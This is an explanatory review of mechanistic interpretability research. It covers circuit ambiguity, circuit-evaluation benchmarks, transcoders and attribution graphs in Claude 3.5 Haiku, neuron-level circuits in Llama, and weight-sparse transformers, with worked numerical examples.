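Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

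One reply to this result is that the search counts every subgraph that works, so two of the 85 circuits may differ by only one connection. Another is that the test requires faithfulness but not completeness. In the example with two routes, each route passes as a separate explanation, but only the circuit with both is complete. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest requiring researchers to justify what they leave out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

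Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these small networks, although their size has the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues also consider the more relaxed view that several explanations are acceptable if each one helps people predict or control the network. This may be enough for some purposes, but not for finding the steps a network actually follows.

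In a second experiment, Yavuz looked for alternatives in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions took two steps. To reach the answer "Scar", for example, a model first had to identify the main character of *The Lion King* as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This made the model prefer the first-step answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

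A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. Yavuz also judged these separate subsets only by the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model would write.

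### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Testing every subset quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Without a shortcut, researchers would need to check all of them to be sure of having the smallest faithful circuit.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examined whether the search for circuits has shortcuts. They turned many versions of the search into precise mathematical problems about multi-layer perceptrons. Many of these are intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Several stay intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that mechanistic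 interpretability may have fundamental limits.

The proofs concern the worst case, however, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and his co-authors also found that some less ambitious versions of the problem are tractable. Practical methods such as ACDC don't guarantee the smallest circuit anyway. The results rule out a fast method that always finds the best circuit, but not methods that usually find a good one.

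### Right answers and wrong answers

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1% of indirect-object sentences, so a circuit can have an excellent average score without reproducing any of these errors. Goh's proposal to judge a replacement network by its accuracy had the same weakness. In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the problem by scoring right and wrong answers separately. To reproduce an error, a circuit had to give the same wrong answer as the model. Their indirect-object test drew on 100,000 sentences, of which the model got 884 wrong. With mean ablation, the results were:

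| Circuit | Size | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (a form of attribution patching) | 6,498 connections | about 99% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | about 98% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 in this test. With only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer whenever it failed to reproduce one of GPT-2 small's errors, so it would get slightly more sentences right than the model itself. The target for the three automated methods was all of the model's predicted probabilities, including those on sentences the model got wrong, so the gap doesn't come from rewarding only right answers.

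One possible explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that were equally close. The gap hardly changed for the hand-found circuit, which reproduced 94.9% of these right answers and 14.8% of the errors, but it disappeared on some other tasks. On hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 54.9% of the errors, compared with 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the equally close ones. The problem is common but not universal. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one circuit reproduced slightly more of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

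Giving errors half the total weight in ACDC's search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding 63 outputs to the hand-found circuit, each from a particular head at a particular position, worked better. On new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, and the share of right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

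Zhang and colleagues also used the extension to show how some of the errors arise. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but GPT-2 small predicts "Courtney". They changed only what the added heads read at the object's position, as if the object were a snack. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. The object therefore affects which name the model predicts, even though it plays no part in the method that Wang and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues did not establish what about the object matters, or whether similar extensions would work for other circuits.

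### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could compare methods on the same models and tasks. One part tests how well a method finds circuits. The method supplies circuits of increasing size, and MIB plots their faithfulness against the share of connections they keep. MIB then scores the method by the area under this curve, where higher is better, and by the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where 0 is best.

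In a competition based on MIB, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report notable gains from combining several methods and from regularisation, which makes a method less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP, a method they helped to develop, did better on MIB than any other attribution method. RelP estimates each component's effect after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for one input.

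A good MIB score doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. On easy science questions, the circuits that Zhang and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.99 for the first area and 0.04 for the second, both near ideal. Yet circuits with 5% to 20% of the connections reproduced right answers 15 to 21 percentage points more often than wrong answers that were equally close.

MIB also tests only whether a method finds the right parts of a model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explanations of what those parts do have rarely been benchmarked, and proposes a benchmark for language models that write such explanations. Comparing these models' explanations with published ones is risky, because a language model may have memorised the published ones during training.

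## Learned features in place of neurons, and the case for returning to neurons, from 2023

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit treats whole attention heads as units and doesn't explain the neurons, which are hard to explain because so many are polysemantic. From 2023, researchers increasingly traced circuits through units they had trained for the purpose instead of neurons. In 2026, one group argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early.

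The learned features first came from sparse autoencoders. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Gorton later applied the same method to InceptionV1.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how the next MLP layer uses them. A feature usually affects many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. To learn how a feature before an MLP layer influences one after it, a researcher would have to follow it through all those neurons, and the answer would change with the input.

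### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. It reads the layer's input, x, and learns to predict the layer's output, y:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

y ≈ W_dec·f + b_dec

This has the same form as the MLP layer, but with many more hidden units, called features. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. Each feature reads from the direction given by its row of W_enc and writes to the direction given by its column of W_dec.

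Suppose feature A writes (2, 0, 1) to the residual stream and feature B, in a later layer, reads (1, 3, 1). The weight between them is 2·1 + 0·3 + 1·1 = 3. If A's activation is 4 on some input, it adds 12 to B's sum, and if A is off, it adds nothing. The weight is 3 for every input because no nonlinear function lies on the direct route between the two features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave such fixed weights as their main motive, because they wanted to describe how circuits behave in general, including the parts that run through MLP layers. Turner and his co-authors later calculated such weights for every pair of units in their tiny language model.

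### Replacing the MLP layers for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this to map how a model produces its next word for a single prompt. They worked at Anthropic and studied an 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

They first changed the transcoder. Models often repeat a feature from layer to layer, which makes the map longer without adding information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven features that all meant Copenhagen. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is:

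ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ)·a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

The list a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds what they write to layer ℓ. With this design, the seven Copenhagen features merged into features in layer 1. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The researchers then substituted these features for all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model. The new model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases didn't raise the score. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% for GPT-2 small. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up.

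A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues made three corrections for each prompt. They ran the original model, recorded its attention shares and rescaling factors, and held both fixed. They also measured the transcoder's error at every layer and position and added it back. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections force this match, it is not evidence that the features perform the same computation as the neurons they replace.

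With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The contributions to a feature therefore add up exactly to its value before the threshold. An attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source to a target is the source's activation multiplied by the weight between them. That weight is the sum over every route that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature.

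### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its best-known example, Haiku is given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas and completes it with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. A language model might also use Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

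The graph has a group of features labelled "say Austin", which raise the score of that word. With invented numbers, the contributions to one of them might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6 |

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They turn the sizes of the contributions to each node into shares. In this example, "Texas" has a share of 50% and "Dallas" about 8%. If "Dallas" also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence through "Texas" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and its total influence on "say Austin" is about 0.48. If the matrix A holds all the shares, the influence over paths of every length is:

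A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

One matrix inversion therefore covers all the paths without listing them. For a single prompt, at least, this avoids the exponential growth that made it hopeless to read paths one by one. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing only 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they also grouped similar features by hand into "supernodes".

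In the Dallas graph, one route leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". Another leads from the word "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin", and a weaker route skips Texas. Haiku therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step by swapping the Texas features for California ones, and Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the Texas features help cause the answer rather than only accompany it.

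Arithmetic gives a more exact example, because researchers can check what a feature does on every sum of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one set of paths and works out the last digit along another. The second set of paths includes a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed correct and the last digit was wrong, as the graph implied. Suppressing the features for the 9 instead produced 91. The team did not claim it could predict which wrong digit would appear.

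They also explained why Haiku needs such intermediate features. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, u(x) + v(y). Therefore:

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a feature exceeds its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also exceed it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs at least two steps to do it.

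These are some of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only part of what the model did.

### What the graphs leave out

Each graph explains one prompt. The weights between features are the same for all prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the model more generally by reading those weights directly. This worked for addition, where they could look at only the few thousand features that matter. Elsewhere, interference weights made most connections hard to understand.

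Because the attention shares are frozen, the graphs also can't show why a head attends where it does. They therefore miss the main step in how an induction head works, which the 2021 research could explain, and the researchers called this a kind of regression. Similarly, a graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after option B, but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

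An attention score depends on the contents of two positions, so researchers have to attribute it to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the graphs to include these attributions.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. Graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, which helps to explain when it makes things up. A graph shows this suppression only if a researcher already suspects it and adds the features by hand.

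Experiments on the original model support the graphs mainly over short distances. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the team disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably in later layers, and tracing a behaviour back to the input means following it through many layers.

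The labels are also less exact than they look. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", but no single "say 'during'" feature was active on all twelve. In the arithmetic study, the team at first thought a feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on every sum, which nobody can do for a feature about refusing requests.

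Goel, Kauvar and Turner gave a further example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). When they asked a model the colour of grass, two active features looked like "green" features by the usual tests. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature connected mainly to features for colour codes in web pages, and suppressing it did change the model's answer about the code for green.

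They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. Given only those texts, the model scored 0.457, little better than chance, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355.

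### Replacements that take a different route

A sparse autoencoder only has to describe activations, but a transcoder has to imitate a calculation, and it may do so in a different way from the original network. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits that he underestimated how much this difference mattered. His example is a network that computes the absolute value of each input, using one ReLU neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Trained on varied data, a transcoder found these same two features for each input. Olah then made one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the data, and the transcoder developed a feature that recognises p and outputs p. The original network treats p like any other input, but training rewards the transcoder for having few active features, so it uses one feature for p instead of three.

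Both methods give the right answer on p, but they differ when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs, and no other feature is active. On p, it gives 3 − 2 = 1 for each output. If x1 falls to 0.7, it gives 0.7 for all three, while the original network gives 0.7, 1 and 1. A researcher reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

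One possible remedy uses a layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, the first three rows and columns of the original network's table have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the special feature fills that whole block with ones. When Olah penalised the difference between the two tables during training, the special feature disappeared, although some of the other features remained slightly off. He asked readers to treat the note as preliminary. He also expects that matching the tables perfectly would be a mistake in real models, because superposition adds small effects that a good explanation should leave out.

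Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can't stray very far, because it has to match the original after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since an early feature can write directly to the output of a much later layer. In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed what can follow. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is the exclusive "or". Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false:

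- First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- Second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer therefore gives 2 − 1 = 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise, which it can only do by using the first layer's results.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote the final answer directly. If the original network worked this way, cutting the connection between its two layers would make no difference, but it can't compute the answer without that connection. Separate transcoders for each layer correctly recovered the network's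 two steps.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it is smaller when one early feature does later layers' work than when separate features do it. The penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, their combined length is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4.

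The post also reports signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way were about equally active across layers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder even led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the same sentence. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Separate transcoders revealed some features for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that general grammar helps the model to recall the text. Weakening the verb features made Gemma write "selling" instead, and the verb form changed similarly in a licence the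 researchers invented. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so the cross-layer version could be right about the licence. But the verb features affected the output in two different texts, so the shorter graph probably left something out. One reader of the post cared about such differences only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input, and that the point of tracing a circuit is to learn which one the model uses. The researchers propose penalizing features separately for each layer they write to. Another reader had tried this on a Qwen model and saw little change in how active the different layers were.

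Goodfire compared cross-layer features with a circuit that other researchers had described in terms of neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Depending on the starting year, the neurons in that circuit raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Some of the cross-layer features clearly related to larger numbers, but the most influential one favoured high numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14. The features may divide the rule for choosing a later year into pieces that the neurons don't, and it is unclear whether the model also divides it that way.

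### Counting neurons in the right place

Ameisen and colleagues had good reasons for accepting these risks. In their tests, features from both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on every measure, including how easily a language model could interpret them. For this comparison, they set to zero every neuron whose activation fell below a chosen threshold. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never tried the obvious alternative of keeping all the neurons and tracing them with the same kind of method.

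Earlier studies that found neurons inferior to learned features often had a more basic problem. They used the outputs of an MLP layer as its "neurons". An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and it combines their activations into 4,096 outputs, which it adds to the residual stream. A single neuron can write to all of these outputs, so describing what it does may take thousands of them. The outputs also have no nonlinear function of their own, and in the toy models of superposition, features lined up with neurons because of that nonlinear function.

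Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neuron activations with circuits made of MLP outputs on subject-verb agreement, where Llama has to choose "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" and "has" after "The secretary near the cars". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. At similar faithfulness and completeness, the circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller. They found the same gap in Gemma 2 2B.

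The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of sparse-autoencoder features. The remaining gap came from the method for choosing units. The standard method, Integrated Gradients, changes the input or activation in small steps and averages the gradient, which takes many calculations and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP instead, which needs only one backward pass through the model. Let v(x) be a neuron's activation on the original sentence, v(x′) its activation on the altered one, and m the difference in score between the two verbs:

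attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

RelP calculates the gradient, ∂m/∂v, with the attention shares and rescaling factors held fixed, as in an attribution graph. Llama's neurons also need two more rules. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, g and u, and a third factor between 0 and 1 that depends on g. RelP freezes the third factor. It also halves the gradient through the multiplication, because otherwise it would count the result twice. For example, if the frozen factor is 1, g is 3 and u is 4, the activation is 12. The gradient is 4 for g and 3 for u, so multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the results gives 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. Halving the gradients gives the correct total of 12.

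With RelP, about 200 of Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the autoencoder features. Unlike a transcoder's features, neurons leave no error to add back, and using them doesn't require training a second network that might work differently from the first.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, since the test ablates the other neurons but leaves the attention heads running, just as Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in GPT-2. The connections are also far from sparse. Among the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many weights to read one at a time, the way Olah's group did for curve detectors.

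### The state-capital circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas study with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five likeliest answers. For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey's team had found in Haiku:

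| Group | Neurons | What their descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals in English or several languages, and Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | states in English or several languages, and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston in one case, various places in Texas in the other |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", in one case |

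The researchers tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's first choice, and the changes matched the labels. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capital of another state. The test is fairly lenient, because the researchers reported one multiplier for each group. They also found that changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions.

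Analyses of two different models, using two different kinds of unit, found the same steps, which makes it more likely that the steps are real. This is weaker evidence that the neuron circuit is easy to read, because the team had the published answer to guide them and set aside 234 of the 257 neurons, even though those 234 also contributed to the output.

They had already excluded 12 other neurons by hand. These appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no information about any particular task. Removing them from a diagram is reasonable if the aim is to explain why Llama outputs "Austin" and not "Sacramento". But a neuron that is always active may still be necessary, as Yavuz found in Qwen. Ameisen and colleagues similarly left "boring" but necessary features out of their simplified graphs. The 12 neurons were excluded only in the case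 studies, so their exclusion doesn't explain why 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement.

### What sparse neuron circuits imply about superposition

These experiments measure how many neurons matter for one narrow task. They don't show that neurons have clear meanings or that superposition is a minor problem, because superposition concerns how many features share those neurons over all inputs. InceptionV1's neuron that responds to both cats and cars, for example, would look like a clean cat detector in a study that used only pictures of cats.

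The neurons Arora and colleagues found have mixed meanings. In the circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the neuron with the highest score at the last word activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. In a study of addition, they found neurons that tracked each possible last digit of the answer. The description of one neuron for answers ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. Its role in arithmetic became clear only when they plotted its contribution to every sum.

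To check that they weren't finding patterns by chance, they also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9. They found none, as they expected for a model that writes numbers in base ten. So individual neurons can have a precise role within a task even if they have other roles elsewhere, which is enough to make them useful for tracing a known behaviour. To describe the whole model from its weights, researchers would still have to separate all of each neuron's roles.

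The comparison with learned features is also limited to particular sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries eight times the size of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues matched the size of circuits built from these, but did not run the same test on cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had already said that researchers could use their method with neurons and still learn something useful. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether learned features add enough to justify the effort they require and the errors they introduce.

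Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically. They also suggest that neurons may be more useful now than earlier work implied, because two design changes in newer language models may encourage sparse activity. These models have MLP layers in which one set of values switches another on or off, and some of these models also send each token through only a few of many separate MLP blocks. The researchers have not tested this possible explanation.

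## Networks trained to have few connections, from 2022

The circuit that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama for choosing between "has" and "have" still had about 100,000 connections. If the network uses that many connections to make the choice, a better tracing method won't reduce the number. Researchers at Anthropic hope to find and remove the interference weights in a trained model, leaving a sparse model, one with few connections. A more direct approach is to train the network to be sparse from the start.

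The first attempts limited neurons' activity rather than their connections. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave a transformer's MLP layers a new nonlinear function, the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share of the layer. Values of 4, 1 and 0 become about 3.7, 0.05 and 0. If three neurons with values of 4 represented a feature together, each would fall to about 1.3, so the function discourages the network from spreading a feature over several neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this increased the fraction of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But the function doesn't limit the weights, so even a neuron with a clear meaning can have thousands of connections to interpret.

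Another idea is to give each neuron a position and penalise weights between distant neurons during training. This favours short connections but doesn't set the number of connections.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections directly. They trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7 would give 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero could still become nonzero later, because the next step adjusted all the weights.

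Training started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The team also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero at each point where they measured them. They kept a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, the same information that a transformer with no layers learns, so that the sparse weights did not have to store it.

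The limit on nonzero weights discourages superposition, because a neuron needs ten weights to read a feature that occupies ten channels of the residual stream (ten of the numbers in its running sum), but only one to read a feature with its own channel. The researchers could also widen a model without adding nonzero weights, which gave more features room for a channel of their own. One of them wrote in the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage is a guarantee that interactions are sparse and include no interference weights.

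To test whether the models were easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different commands.

For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. The pruning method trains an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node that stays on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation).

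The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full sparse model made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making the models sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while making them wider improved the trade-off.

### From an opening quotation mark to a closing one

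The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the model first records double quotation marks in one residual channel and single ones in another. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. They roughly correspond to h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 in the two-neuron network at the start.

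An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to wherever the key is large. With invented numbers and a query of 1, the text `("hello world` might give:

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 5 | 2 | 0.987 |
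| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The head's output is 0.987 × 2, or about 1.97, which raises the score of a double closing mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would be −2 and the output about −1.97, which would raise the score of a single closing mark instead.

The circuit explains both what the head copies and why it attends to the opening mark, which attribution graphs with frozen attention could not show. Each of its nine edges is a single weight, so it is also much finer than the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, whose units are whole attention heads. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so they may have other functions too. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code, some but not all responded to exactly one thing.

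### A prediction about long lists

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head attends evenly to the text, so its output is the average of that channel over all the tokens. A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer by activating only above a threshold.

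An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the cut-off is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
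| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues correctly predicted both kinds of error from the circuit. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and the error tracked the activation of the channel that holds the average. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have predicted this failure.

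Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets by averaging too. But other methods of counting could also get worse as a list grows, and the team did not trace the dense models' circuits to find out.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. In its simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified version also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers merged by hand some parts that seemed to duplicate each other, and acknowledged that merging can hide superposition. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task.

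They understood a third circuit only partly. When code sets a variable called "current" to an empty set, one head copies the variable's name onto the token for the set. Later, when "current" appears again, another head attends to the token carrying that name and copies its type forward. An induction head relies on an earlier head in much the same way.

### What the sparse models cost

A researcher needed roughly a day to explain each of these three circuits, and Gao and colleagues had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. At this level of detail, a complicated behaviour in a more capable model would involve an extremely large circuit, so they expect to need automated help reading it.

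The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because hardware can't easily take advantage of scattered zeros. The team had difficulty getting past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think better methods could reduce the computation needed, but that sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

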